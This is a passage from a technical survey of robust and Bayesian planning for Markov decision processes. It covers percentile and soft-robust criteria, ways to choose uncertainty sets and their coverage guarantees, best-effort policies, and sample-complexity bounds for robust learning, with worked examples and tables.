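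If the kernel is uncertain, that argument fails because the visit counts also vary from model to model. For Dirichlet posteriors, which result from counting transitions, Delage and Mannor instead maximize a second-order approximation to the posterior mean. The loss on the percentile criterion is of order $1/\sqrt{\epsilon N}$, where $N$ is the number of times the least-observed state-action pair appears in the data, so the guarantee is weak if any pair is rare. Mannor described the method as tractable for about 1,000 states.

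A planner can also approximate the percentile with a robust MDP, as in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019). If the uncertainty set contains at least $1-\epsilon$ of the posterior probability, a policy's robust value is never above its percentile, but it may be far below. *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with one action and three outcomes, with rewards of 0.25, 0.25 and −1 and a Dirichlet posterior with parameters 10, 10 and 1. The 20th percentile of the expected reward is about 0.15. An L1 ball fitted to 100 posterior samples gives a worst case of only 0.025, because the adversary can raise the probability of the bad outcome from about 0.04 to 0.18.

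The "k-of-N" method, which the survey credits to Katherine Chen and Michael Bowling (2012), approximates posterior CVaR without uncertainty sets. An adversary draws $N$ models from the posterior, keeps the $k$ that are worst for the policy, and picks one at random. Algorithms developed for games with hidden information can solve this problem to any desired accuracy. But the optimal policy may depend on the entire history, so when the kernel is uncertain, the computation can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

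Lobo and colleagues prove that the soft-robust problem is NP-hard even for policies without memory, and even at $\lambda=0$, when the planner only maximizes the posterior mean. Their exact method is a mixed-integer program that finds the best deterministic policy in small problems. For larger ones, they approximate the problem with a robust MDP, using the fact that the soft-robust value is a worst-case average over reweighted posteriors. The adversary can multiply the probability of each model by any factor between $1-\lambda$ and $1-\lambda+\lambda/\alpha$, as long as the probabilities still sum to 1. At $\lambda=0.5$ and $\alpha=0.1$, the factors range from 0.5 to 5.5.

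Derman and colleagues' 2018 method scales better because it plans with the average kernel, but it solves a different problem. They define their objective as the average of returns across kernels and treat this as equal to the return under the average kernel. The two can differ if the kernel is unknown but fixed. Suppose a machine breaks with probability 0.1 per step in one model and 0.9 in another, and the models are equally likely. In both, repairs succeed with probability 0.5 per step. The machine runs about 60% of the time on average across the two models, but 50% of the time under the average kernel.

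In the cart-pole and pendulum experiments, the soft-robust agents generally outperformed the robust agents near the nominal model and the ordinary agents far from it. The weights on the models were drawn at random, not estimated from data, so the experiments show that averaging can produce intermediate behavior, but not that a planner can learn suitable weights.

Minimax regret is also hard because changing the kernel in one state can raise both the policy's return and the best achievable return, and which rises more depends on the other states. An adversary therefore can't find the largest regret by treating each state separately, even if the uncertainty set is rectangular. Steimle et al. (2021), in *Decomposition methods for solving Markov decision processes with multiple models*, credit Ahmed and coauthors with minimizing the largest regret over a list of models in finite-horizon problems.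 They report that exact methods for multiple-model problems had relied on mixed-integer programs and been limited to small MDPs. Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*, say that tree search, which Marc Rigter and coauthors used for Bayesian planning in 2021, also fails to scale to high-dimensional tasks.

### The dispute over the worst case

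The main Bayesian objection to worst-case planning is that it ignores how likely each model is. With the interval from 0.5 to 0.9, the robust driver acts as though the new route's success rate were 0.5, although the posterior probability that it is 0.5 or less is only 11%. Widening the set to every model the posterior allows would be worse, because a Dirichlet posterior rules out no distribution over the listed next states. The survey therefore calls the worst case over all of them "useless".

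Ni and colleagues show how penalizing uncertainty can reduce an agent's reward. In their example, an agent has 100 pulls to divide between two slot-machine arms. The data show that the first arm pays off half the time but contain no pulls of the second. With a large enough penalty for uncertainty, the agent never tries the second arm, however good it is. Their Bayesian agent tries it briefly and then commits to whichever arm seems better. This agent earns slightly less than the cautious one if the second arm is worse than the first, and much more if the second arm is better.

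Bayesian planning also removes the optimizer's curse, at least in theory. Lobo and colleagues prove that when a planner maximizes the posterior mean return, the chosen policy's actual return matches its estimate on average. Each policy's estimate is its expected return over the models that might be true given the data, and this holds even for a policy chosen because its estimate was the highest. In their simulation with 5 states and 3 actions, planning with the observed transition frequencies produced returns well below the estimates, and planning with the average kernel reduced the shortfall only slightly.

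A critic could reply that all of this depends on the prior. In Lobo and colleagues' simulation, the planner's prior was correct by construction because the true kernel was drawn from it. In Ni and colleagues' example, the agent represents its posterior with an ensemble of neural networks. The data contain nothing about the second arm, so the networks' disagreement about it depends on their design and training, which in effect serve as the prior.

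A different prior can reverse a decision even when there are data. If the driver's prior for the new route had been worth ten earlier trips with three successes, the posterior mean would be 0.5 instead of 0.667, and a Bayesian driver would take the known route. More trips would eventually outweigh the prior, but this can't happen for a disaster that the data give no information about. In Ghosh and colleagues' example with a cost of 200, taking the action loses 1.01 per step on average if the bad model has probability 1%, but gains 0.80 if it has probability 0.1%. If the two models agree on everything in the dataset, more of the same data won't show which probability is right. A worst-case planner that includes the bad model declines the action whatever that model's probability.

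Whether a Bayesian agent can safely experiment also depends on the consequences of a mistake. A bad pull of a slot machine loses at most one reward, so the agent can experiment. If a bad action could end the run, the agent would have no chance to use what it learned, so it would have to decide based on its prior.

The survey describes one partial remedy, PAC-Bayesian bounds, which hold even if the prior is wrong. They can help a planner decide whether to trust the posterior or an estimate from the data alone, but the survey found few empirical results. Lin and colleagues use another compromise, averaging over the models in an ensemble that predict the lowest values, with more weight on the worst. Their bound on how far this average can exceed the true return assumes that the ensemble contains the true model with high probability. Robust planning relies on much the same assumption about its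 uncertainty set.

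## Choosing the uncertainty set and avoiding overconservatism

A robust planner needs an uncertainty set. If the set is too small, it may exclude the true kernel, and the robust value is then no longer a guarantee. If the set is too large, the planner is overconservative, giving up reward to guard against kernels that the data have nearly ruled out.

### A confidence region from counts

The standard construction puts an L1 ball around the observed transition frequencies for each state and action. The L1 distance between two distributions is twice the largest difference in the probability they give to any group of next states. For one group fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality says that the frequency in $n$ observations exceeds the true probability by $\rho/2$ or more with probability at most $e^{-n\rho^2/2}$. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, there are $2^S$ groups to check for each of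 $SA$ pairs. The union bound says that the chance of at least one failure is at most the sum of the separate chances. All the balls therefore contain the true distributions with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

$$\rho_{s,a}=\sqrt{\frac{2}{n_{s,a}}\log\frac{SA\,2^S}{\delta}},$$

where $n_{s,a}$ is the number of observations of the pair. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, describe sets of this kind as widely used. The table gives the radius for three actions and 95% confidence.

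| States | 100 observations per pair | 1,000 per pair | 10,000 per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 3.75 | 1.19 | 0.38 |

With 1,000 states and 100 observations per state-action pair, the ball's radius exceeds 2, the largest possible L1 distance between two distributions, so the ball contains every distribution and the data have no effect. Even with 10,000 observations per pair, or 30 million in all, the adversary can move 19% of the probability at every step.

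When every ball contains all distributions, the robust Bellman equation reduces to

$$V(s)=\max_a r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{s'}V(s').$$

The last term is the same for every action, so the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward, regardless of where it leads. An uncertainty set this large makes the policy shortsighted and possibly more dangerous than the nominal policy.

Robust values can be far too low in small problems too. The machine from earlier sections has two states and one action, and its true value is about 50. After 50 steps without a breakdown, the radius is 0.45, so the adversary can lower the survival probability from 1 to 0.77, which gives a robust value of 4.3. The robust value reaches half the true value only after about 6,200 observed steps. Much of the loss comes from the loose inequality rather than the shortage of data. For the same 50 steps, the exact 95%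 lower limit on the survival probability is $0.05^{1/50}$, or about 0.94, which gives a value of 15.

A planner with a posterior can instead sample kernels from it and, for each state-action pair, use the smallest ball around the sample mean that contains a fraction $1-\delta/(SA)$ of the samples. This removes the $2^S$ term but still divides $\delta$ among the pairs. With 200 states, two actions and $\delta = 0.05$, each ball may leave out only one sample in 8,000. In *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*, Behzadian and colleagues call this reliance on the union bound impractical when there are many states and actions.

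### What coverage guarantees

Let $\hat R$ be the best robust value over the set $\mathcal{P}$, $\hat\pi$ the policy that attains it and $P^*$ the true kernel. The coverage guarantee is

$$\Pr(P^*\in\mathcal{P})\ge1-\delta\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\Pr\big(\hat R\le R(\hat\pi,P^*)\big)\ge1-\delta .$$

When the set contains $P^*$, the robust value is a lower bound for every policy, including the one with the highest worst-case value, so the optimizer's curse does not invalidate the bound. This holds even if the set is not rectangular.

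The frequentist version takes the probability over datasets that the true kernel might have produced, while the Bayesian version takes it over kernels given the observed dataset, so the Bayesian probability depends on the prior.

The guarantee does not ensure that the policy is good, since the set of all kernels satisfies it with certainty. A low bound can still be useful because, as Petrik and Russell point out, the people responsible may take it as a reason to collect more data or keep the policy they already have.

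### Why coverage is more than a planner needs

A robust value can be a valid lower bound even if the uncertainty set doesn't contain the true kernel. In the two-route example, suppose the driver's set contains only 0.49, the 10th percentile of the posterior for the new route's success rate. This set has no chance of containing the exact success rate, but its robust value is a correct lower bound with probability 90%. The usual 90% interval starts lower, at 0.44, because it leaves out 5% of the posterior at each end, and the 5% at the top covers success rates that are higher than expected, which can't hurt the driver.

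The same reasoning applies to each state and action. Given a value function $v$, let $g$ be a number such that the true expected next value is below $g$ with posterior probability at most $\delta/(SA)$. The set only has to contain one distribution under which the expected next value is at most $g$. A confidence region provides a bound that is valid simultaneously for every value function, and hence every policy, but the planner needs one only for the policy it will use.

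Petrik and Russell show that knowing only the order of the states by value reduces the $2^S$ in the radius to $S$. With three actions and 95% confidence, 100 states in a known order need about the same radius as 10 states in an unknown order.

### Fitting the set to the value function

The difficulty is that the value function depends on the set, and the best set depends on the value function. Petrik and Russell's algorithm, RSVF (robustification with sensible value functions), alternates between them:

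1. Start with a guess at the value function.
2. For each state and action, find the smallest L1 ball that contains a sufficiently bad distribution for every value function on the list so far.
3. Solve the robust MDP with these balls.
4. If the balls are also adequate for the resulting value function, stop. Otherwise, add it to the list and return to step 2.

The algorithm may never stop, in which case the planner can fall back on the ordinary posterior balls wherever the condition in step 4 fails.

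In one test, an action led to one of five states, with values from 1 to 5, and the planner had to bound the action's expected value with 95% confidence. Across 200 simulated datasets, the bounds from confidence regions never failed. RSVF's bounds failed about 5% of the time, the rate that 95% confidence allows, and were the tightest of those with a guarantee. On RiverSwim, a standard benchmark with six states, RSVF again gave the tightest bounds, but no robust method's bound failed in 100 repetitions. With a true failure rate of 5%, the probability of seeing no failures would be 0.6%. Even RSVF is therefore too conservative over many steps, as Petrik and Russell acknowledge.

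Behzadian and colleagues keep the coverage condition but change the shape of the set. They define its span along a vector of next-state values $z$ as

$$\beta_z=\max_{p_1,p_2\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}\big(p_1(s')-p_2(s')\big)z(s'),$$

which is the range of expected values within the set. They prove that the robust value is at most $\max_{s,a}\beta_z/(1-\gamma)$ below the best return any policy could guarantee under the percentile criterion. Volume doesn't appear in the bound. A set can be wide in directions that barely affect the value, as long as it is narrow in the direction that does.

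The method first solves the average model to get a value function, then replaces the L1 distance with a weighted one, $\sum_{s'}w(s')|p(s')-\bar p(s')|$, where $\bar p$ is the posterior mean. States with unusually high or low values get larger weights, so changing their probabilities uses more of the adversary's budget. The weights change how much of the posterior the set contains, so the method then refits the radius.

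In the earlier example with rewards of 0.25, 0.25 and −1, they report that a uniform ball guarantees −0.06 with 80% confidence, and a weighted ball of about the same volume guarantees 0.16. No set with 80% coverage can guarantee more than the 20th percentile, which is 0.153, so the 0.16 presumably includes some sampling error.

They also compared the two shapes on five benchmark problems at 95% confidence. The table shows how far the guarantee falls below the best return in the average model, as a fraction of that return's size.

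| Problem | Bayesian, uniform | Bayesian, weighted | Frequentist, uniform | Frequentist, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Machine replacement | 1.56 | 0.41 | 5.83 | 1.05 |
| Population growth | 5.24 | 1.84 | 5.66 | 5.55 |
| Inventory | 0.97 | 0.90 | 1.05 | 0.99 |
| Cart-pole | 0.77 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

Weighting cuts the loss by a factor of 2.8 on average in the Bayesian tests and 1.6 in the frequentist ones, where almost all of the gain comes from RiverSwim and machine replacement. These figures measure the performance the planner can guarantee, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from a better policy rather than a tighter bound on a similar one.

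### Independent worst cases and impossible kernels

Even if each ball has the right size and shape, a rectangular set allows the worst case to occur in every state at once. Suppose a trip has ten road segments, and the estimated travel time for each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one minute. The 95th percentile of the total error is 5.2 minutes. A planner that allows for the 95th percentile on each segment adds 16.4 minutes. If it first divides the 5% among the segments, as the union bound requires, it adds 25.8 minutes.

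The excess is large because the errors are independent and mostly cancel. If rain affected all ten segments equally, 16.4 minutes would be the correct allowance. When the errors are independent, a $k$-rectangular set can reduce the excess.

A poorly chosen distance can also fill the uncertainty set with kernels that make no sense. Behzadian and colleagues let the designer exclude physically impossible transitions from an L1 ball by giving them infinite weight. In their review of robust MDPs, *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, Ou and Bi (2024) criticize early models that defined the set by linear constraints on the probabilities, because these constraints can represent statistical uncertainty very badly.

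Excluding transitions merely because they are missing from the data is riskier. Petrik and Russell did this in their tests to make the Hoeffding sets less conservative. After 50 steps without a breakdown, this rule would allow only a survival probability of 1 for the machine, so the robust planner would repeat the nominal planner's overestimate.

### When every policy looks equally bad

The worst case can be so bad that every policy does equally badly in it. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two states, only one of which gives a reward. From the other state, the first action reaches the rewarding state with probability $\xi$ and the second with probability $2\xi$, where $\xi$ can be anything from 0 to 0.5. At $\xi=0$ the process never reaches the rewarding state, so every policy has a robust value of 0 and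 robust value iteration may return any of them. Yet the second action is better at every other $\xi$. With $\gamma=0.9$, the second action has a value of 2.5 and the first 1.4 when $\xi=0.1$, and the values are 6.2 and 4.5 when $\xi=0.5$.

One policy strictly dominates another if its return is at least as high under every kernel in the set and higher under at least one. A policy is best-effort if no other policy strictly dominates it. Abate and colleagues prove that every s-rectangular robust MDP has a policy that is both robust-optimal and best-effort. If only one policy is robust-optimal, it is also best-effort. If several are tied, their algorithm keeps those with the highest return under the best kernel in the set. If a tie remains, the algorithm compares how quickly each policy's return rises as the kernel moves away from the worst case, and then how slowly the return falls as the kernel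 moves away from the best case.

They tested this on grids where an agent could make each move with either of two actions. One action had a fixed probability of slipping, and the other had an uncertain probability that was never higher than the fixed one. PRISM, a program for analyzing MDPs, tended to keep whichever action came first in the file. It chose the better action in about 22% of states when that action came second and in 85–90% when it came first. With the best-case step added, it chose the better action in 100% of states. The extra step at most roughly doubled the running time, and it added about 11% on the largest grid, which had 10,000 states.

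The method does not lower the worst-case return, but it only breaks exact ties. It still rejects a policy whose worst-case return is 0.001 lower, even if that policy's return is far higher under every plausible kernel. Abate and colleagues leave such near-ties to future work.

### The price of robustness

To handle near-ties, a planner has to decide how much guaranteed return to give up for nominal return. *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2006) shows how to use linear programming to compute all the efficient policies, those that can't improve on one measure without losing on the other. The method works when only the rewards are uncertain.

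If the transition probabilities are also uncertain, the policy that best balances nominal and worst-case return may depend on the history, and finding it is intractable in general. Memory can help, as it can in Bayesian planning, because a weighted sum of the returns under the nominal and worst kernels resembles an average over two models.

The amount of nominal return given up for a better guarantee varies widely. In the two-route example, with success rates from 0.5 to 0.9, switching to the known route lowers nominal return by 0.1 and raises the guarantee by 0.1. *First-order Policy Optimization for Robust Markov Decision Process* (2022) gives an example in which robustness requires almost no loss of nominal return. The nominally optimal policy does much worse in a similar environment, but another policy is optimal there and within $\epsilon$ of optimal in the nominal model.

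A designer can estimate how much return the robust policy gives up before deployment by comparing its return under the nominal model with that of the nominal policy. This estimate will usually be too high, because the optimizer's curse inflates the nominal policy's estimated return.

Caution makes the most sense when mistakes are serious and data are scarce. Petrik and Russell give the example of ecological management, where collecting data is expensive and decisions have long-term effects. Caution can also compensate for a deliberately simplified model. *RAAM* (Petrik and Subramanian, 2014) studied planners that group many states together and treat each group as one state. Planning for the worst case reduced the bound on lost performance by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 100 at $\gamma=0.99$. The actual loss may fall by much less, because this is a worst-case bound.

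### Evidence for a radius

A designer could try several radii and keep the one whose policy performs best in validation, but the choice depends on the validation environment. In the nominal model, a radius of zero always performs best because the nominal policy is optimal there by definition. In a collection of perturbed models, larger perturbations favor larger radii, so choosing the perturbations effectively determines the radius. Held-out data from the original environment avoid this circularity but can be used to detect only sampling error. Choosing a penalty in offline reinforcement learning raises the same problem.

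Using the same data to fit the weights and set the radius can also invalidate the stated confidence level. Behzadian and colleagues' frequentist bounds require weights that don't depend on the data used to set the radius, so the planner should use a separate dataset for each. Splitting one dataset in half makes the radius 41% larger than it would be with all the data.

The planner can use more than one confidence level. *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2010) uses a series of nested sets, each with its own probability. Suppose the driver is sure that the success rate is between 0.5 and 0.9 and at least 50% sure that it is between 0.6 and 0.8. The worst distribution puts half its probability on 0.6 and half on 0.5, so the new route is worth 0.55 instead of 0.5. Xu and Mannor show that such a problem reduces to a standard robust MDP with one set.

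For sampling error, the best evidence that a set is the right size comes from a calibration test like Petrik and Russell's. The designer simulates many datasets from known kernels and counts how often the bound fails. The set is too small if the failure rate is well above $\delta$, and it can be made smaller if the rate is near zero. The test is informative only if the simulated kernels resemble the real one.

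If the environment itself may change, the radius has to come from records of past changes. Suppose a city has measured 19 year-to-year changes in its traffic and sets the radius to the largest. If next year's change is equally likely to hold any rank among the 20 changes, it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding that radius. The calculation doesn't apply if next year's change is of a kind not in the record, such as the closure of a major bridge.

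## How much data a robust policy needs

The confidence regions in the previous section shrink as data accumulate, and the robust policy approaches the nominal one. This is appropriate if sampling error is the only concern. If the environment may also change between training and deployment, the regions have to keep a minimum radius however much data there is.

In the two-route example, suppose the new route has succeeded on 7,000 of 10,000 attempts instead of 7 of 10. Allowing for sampling error alone, the 95% interval for its success rate is about 0.69 to 0.71, so even a driver who plans for the worst case takes it over the known route, which is worth 0.6. But if roadworks could lower the new route's success rate by 0.15, its worst case is about 0.55, and the driver should stay on the known route. More trips would make the 0.7 estimate more precise but wouldn't reduce the drop that roadworks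 could cause.

Most of the theory on robust learning concerns this second kind of protection. The designer fixes a radius $\rho$ and centers the uncertainty set on the true kernel of the training environment, which the learner must estimate. The sample complexity is the number of observed transitions the learner needs to find, with high probability, a policy whose robust value is within $\epsilon$ of the best achievable. It measures how much data is needed to learn the center of the set, but doesn't help the designer choose the radius.

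In the simplest setting, the learner has access to a generative model, a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action the learner chooses. Chen and colleagues note that this removes the need for exploration, leaving only the statistical problem.

### Total variation and chi-squared sets

Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, studied a learner that samples every state-action pair equally often, counts the transitions, and runs robust value iteration on the estimated kernel. They assume sa-rectangular sets and rewards between 0 and 1. For a total variation radius $\rho$, which is the same as an L1 radius of $2\rho$, they prove that the learner needs about

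$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^2\max\{1-\gamma,\rho\}\,\epsilon^2}$$

samples in total, ignoring constants and logarithms. They also prove a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can do substantially better. Earlier upper bounds had grown with the square of the number of states.

Learning a policy for an ordinary MDP takes about $SA/\big((1-\gamma)^3\epsilon^2\big)$ samples. Learning a robust policy takes no more, and when $\rho$ exceeds $1-\gamma$ it takes fewer, by a factor of $\rho/(1-\gamma)$.

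For chi-squared sets, the upper bound is

$$\frac{SA(1+\rho)}{(1-\gamma)^4\epsilon^2}.$$

At a radius of about 1, this is also the lower bound, so a robust policy needs $1/(1-\gamma)$ times as much data as an ordinary one. The table gives the bounds per state-action pair at $\gamma=0.99$. They omit constants and logarithms, so they are useful for comparing problems but not for estimating how many samples an experiment needs.

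| Uncertainty set | Radius | Lower bound, times $1/\epsilon^2$ | Upper bound, times $1/\epsilon^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary MDP) | 0 | $10^6$ | $10^6$ |
| Total variation | 0.1 | $10^5$ | $10^5$ |
| Total variation | 0.5 | $2\times10^4$ | $2\times10^4$ |
| Chi-squared | 1 | $10^8$ | $10^8$ |
| Chi-squared | 100 | $10^2$ | $10^{10}$ |

In the last row, the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about $1/(1-\gamma)^4$ for chi-squared radii above $1/(1-\gamma)$. As the radius grows, the lower bound rises, falls, then rises again. It exceeds the requirement for an ordinary MDP only at radii between roughly $1-\gamma$ and $(1-\gamma)^{-1/3}$ and above roughly $(1-\gamma)^{-3}$. At $\gamma=0.99$, those ranges are 0.01 to about 5 and above a million. Between 5 and a million, the bounds don't settle whether robust learning needs more data than ordinary learning.

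### Why the shape of the set matters

Total variation makes learning easier because it narrows the range of robust values. Let $M$ and $m$ be the highest and lowest robust values of a policy. From any state, the adversary can send the process to the lowest-valued state with probability $\rho$ and otherwise leave the transition alone. Therefore

$$M\le1+\gamma\big[(1-\rho)M+\rho m\big],\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad M-m\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma+\gamma\rho}.$$

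At $\gamma=0.99$, the range of state values can be as large as 100 without an adversary but only about 9 with one at $\rho=0.1$. An error in a transition probability matters only as much as the next states differ in value, so each error does less harm when the range is narrower. Shi and colleagues show that the squared sampling noise accumulated over a run is at most about the range divided by $(1-\gamma)^2$. Substituting the two ranges gives the bounds for ordinary and robust learning.

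The chi-squared adversary has a different effect, because it can multiply the probability of a rare event many times over. Suppose an action leads to a bad state with probability $p$ and to a good state otherwise. The adversary can raise $p$ to

$$q=p+\sqrt{\rho\,p(1-p)}.$$

At $\rho=1$, a probability of 0.0001 becomes 0.0101, while a probability of 0 stays at 0. The learner therefore has to tell 0.0001 from 0, even though an event with probability 0.0001 has a 37% chance of never appearing in 10,000 samples. A total variation adversary adds at most $\rho$ to either probability, so mistaking 0.0001 for 0 changes the worst-case probability by at most 0.0001.

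A rough calculation gives the extra factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. With $n$ samples, the error in estimating a small $p$ is about $\sqrt{p/n}$. A small change in $p$ changes $q$ by about $\sqrt{\rho}/(2\sqrt p)$ times as much, so the error in $q$ is about $\sqrt{\rho/n}/2$, however rare the event is. In an ordinary MDP, the hard cases have failure probabilities near $1-\gamma$, where the squared error is $(1-\gamma)/n$. At $\rho=1$, the squared error under the chi-squared set is larger by a factor of about $1/(1-\gamma)$, ignoring constants.

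Total variation sets need fewer samples than chi-squared sets, but the two protect against different outcomes. A chi-squared set ignores any outcome missing from the nominal model, while a total variation set includes even physically impossible ones (see the section on the worst-case Bellman equation). Needing fewer samples also doesn't necessarily mean losing less nominal return.

### Long-run average reward

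The bounds above grow without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1, so they give no guarantee for a system that runs indefinitely and is judged by its average reward per step. Until recently, finite-sample results for that case required strong assumptions, for example that the process eventually visits every state under every policy.

Lu, Chen and Si (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, require only that the MDP be weakly communicating. This means that some policy can get from any state to any other, except for states that the process eventually leaves for good under every policy. With a generative model, their algorithm learns a nearly optimal robust policy from about

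$$\frac{SA\,\mathrm{Span}^2}{p_{\min}^2\,\epsilon^2}$$

samples. $\mathrm{Span}$ measures how much the starting state can affect total reward in the long run, and $p_{\min}$ is the smallest positive transition probability in the nominal model. Estimating the best robust average reward, without finding a policy that attains it, requires only one factor of $1/p_{\min}$. The algorithm doesn't need to know the span in advance, and the result covers both sa-rectangular and s-rectangular sets.

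For Kullback–Leibler sets and a related family that includes chi-squared, the radius must also be small enough that the adversary can't remove any nominal transition. Otherwise the adversary could disconnect parts of the state space, and the average reward could depend on the starting state. Total variation and Wasserstein sets work at any positive radius, even if the nominal MDP is not weakly communicating, because they allow some chance of reaching any state from any other.

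The bound for learning a policy grows quickly as $p_{\min}$ shrinks. If the rarest transition has probability 0.01, the bound contains a factor of 10,000. This factor may be avoidable in some cases. The paper lists a 2026 bound by Yang and coauthors for total variation sets that doesn't depend on $p_{\min}$, though it assumes that every policy leads to a single recurring group of states. Lu, Chen and Si prove that their bound on the span is almost tight, but this doesn't show that their sample complexity bound is. Average-reward problems therefore lack the close match between upper and lower bounds that Shi and colleagues found for discounted problems under total variation.

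### Learning without storing a model

Shi and colleagues' algorithms store an estimate of the whole transition kernel. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, that is 10 million probabilities, compared with 10,000 action values for Q-learning. But Q-learning updates an action value toward the reward plus the discounted value of the observed next state, which comes from the training environment rather than the adversary's worst case.

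Jiao and Li's *Provably Efficient Q-learning for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025, revised October 2026) solves this for total variation sets by altering the observations. The worst-case kernel takes probability away from the highest-valued next states. The algorithm imitates this by replacing any observed next state whose value is above a threshold with a fixed state. It sets the threshold using value estimates from an earlier stage of learning, so that the current estimates don't influence their own targets.

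The algorithm learns from a single run of the training environment under a fixed policy. To estimate every action value to within $\epsilon$, it needs about

$$\frac{1}{\mu_{\min}(1-\gamma)^3\max\{1-\gamma,\rho\}\,\epsilon^2}+\frac{t_{\mathrm{mix}}}{\mu_{\min}(1-\gamma)}$$

steps, where $\mu_{\min}$ is the long-run frequency of the least-visited state-action pair and $t_{\mathrm{mix}}$ measures how quickly the process forgets where it started. With a generative model, $1/\mu_{\min}$ becomes $SA$ and the second term disappears. The result is then $1/(1-\gamma)$ times Shi and colleagues' bound. Ordinary Q-learning can't avoid this extra factor, and Jiao and Li think that robust Q-learning can't either, but they haven't proved it. Their guarantee is also for action values, and a policy that follows slightly wrong action values can lose more than $\epsilon$.

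For Kullback–Leibler sets, the difficulty is bias. The worst-case expected value depends on the spread of the next-state values, and a single sample contains no information about spread. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Central Limit Theorem for Two-Time-Scale Approximate Distributionally Robust RL*, replace the exact worst case with an approximation for small radii,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat p}[V]-\sqrt{2\rho\,\mathrm{Var}_{\hat p}(V)},$$

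which is the chi-squared penalty at twice the radius. The mean and the mean square of the next-state value can each be estimated without bias from one sample at a time. The algorithm keeps running averages of both and updates the action values more slowly, so the averages have time to settle.

After $n$ updates, the error relative to the solution of the approximate equation shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, the usual statistical rate. That solution differs from the exact one by at most $\gamma\rho/(1-\gamma)$ times the range of its action values. The theory requires $\gamma(1+\sqrt{2\rho})<1$, so at $\gamma=0.99$ the radius $\rho$ has to be below about 0.00005. Wang and Zhang say the method works at much larger radii in many problems, but the proof doesn't cover those radii. Their result is also asymptotic, so it doesn't give the number of samples needed for a particular accuracy.

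### States the training environment never shows

A generative model can return samples from any state, and Jiao and Li assume a policy that keeps visiting every state-action pair. An agent learning online has neither advantage. It starts each episode in a given state and sees only the states it can reach from there. In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*, Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024) proved that this restriction can make robust learning impossible, however well the agent explores.

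The example has a good state, which gives a reward of 1 per step, and a bad state, which gives no reward. Episodes last three steps and start in the good state. In the training environment, the agent never leaves the good state. From the bad state, one action returns the agent to the good state with high probability and the other with low probability, but the agent doesn't know which is which.

Suppose the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 and the total variation radius is 0.1. Under the worst-case kernel, the agent enters the bad state with probability 0.1 on the first step, and the wrong action there lowers its chance of returning by 0.8. Choosing wrongly therefore reduces robust value by $0.1\times0.8=0.08$ per episode. Since the training data contain nothing about the bad state, the agent can only guess, and in one of the two possible environments it must lose at least 0.04 per episode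 on average. This loss per episode does not shrink with more episodes. In longer versions of the example, the total loss over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps grows in proportion to $\rho HK$.

The problem remains even if every state has some chance of appearing in training. If the agent moves from the good state to the bad one with probability $2^{-H}$ per step, then at $H=30$ it does so about once in a billion steps. An earlier paper claimed that learning is efficient if the training kernel can reach every state, but Lu and colleagues report that this claim rests on an error in the proof.

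They restore efficient learning by assuming that the lowest optimal robust value of any state is zero. Because rewards are nonnegative, no policy can earn a positive worst-case return from such a state. One example is a robot that has fallen over and can't get up. The worst case is then for the adversary to spend its whole budget on sending the agent there, and the agent doesn't have to visit the state to learn what to do in it, since nothing it does there would help. For any value function $V$ with a minimum of zero,

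$$\min_{\mathrm{TV}(p,\hat p)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_p[V]=(1-\rho)\min_{p\,\le\,\hat p/(1-\rho)}\mathbb{E}_p[V].$$

The minimum on the right is the CVaR of the next-state value at level $1-\rho$, and it involves only next states that occur in training. The assumption fits disasters that end the run but not problems the agent could recover from. The bad state in the example is recoverable, but the agent can't learn how to recover from it.

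Under this assumption, their algorithm combines caution about the environment with optimism about what it hasn't tried. It plans against the worst-case kernel but adds a bonus to rarely tried actions, so that the agent collects data on them. It finds a nearly optimal robust policy within about

$$\min\{H,1/\rho\}\,\frac{H^2SA}{\epsilon^2}$$

episodes. At $\rho=0$ this matches the best possible result for ordinary online learning, and at larger radii it has the same form as Shi and colleagues' bound, with $H$ in place of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

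In a revision from July 2026, Lu and colleagues apply the method to a seller whose demand may shift after training. A backlog above a set limit leads to an emergency state that the seller can't leave, so the assumption holds. They also extend the method to two-player games against an opponent that adapts between episodes. For discounted problems in which the adversary can multiply each transition probability only by a limited factor, they obtain a similar bound without assuming a zero-value state, if the discount factor is small enough relative to that limit. This adversary can't use states that never occur in training, so the obstacle no longer arises, but the policy isn't protected against those states. They list several later papers from 2025 that study online learning with other uncertainty sets, with general function approximation and with several players.

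### Large state spaces

All these bounds grow with the number of states or with the rarity of the least-visited pair, so they are of little use for a robot with a camera. One alternative is the $d$-rectangular linear MDP. Its kernel combines $d$ shared factors with known weights, and the adversary perturbs each factor separately, as in the factor model from the section on rectangularity, but here the learner has to estimate the factors from data. Data from one state then help estimate the factors it shares with other states, so the amount of data needed can depend on $d$ instead of the number of states. Lu and colleagues credit Liu and Xu with an efficient online algorithm for this model in 2024, and a follow-up paper that year improved on it. It too relies on a state that gives no reward and can't be left, so a compact model doesn't by itself remove the problem of unseen states.

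## The pessimism principle in offline reinforcement learning

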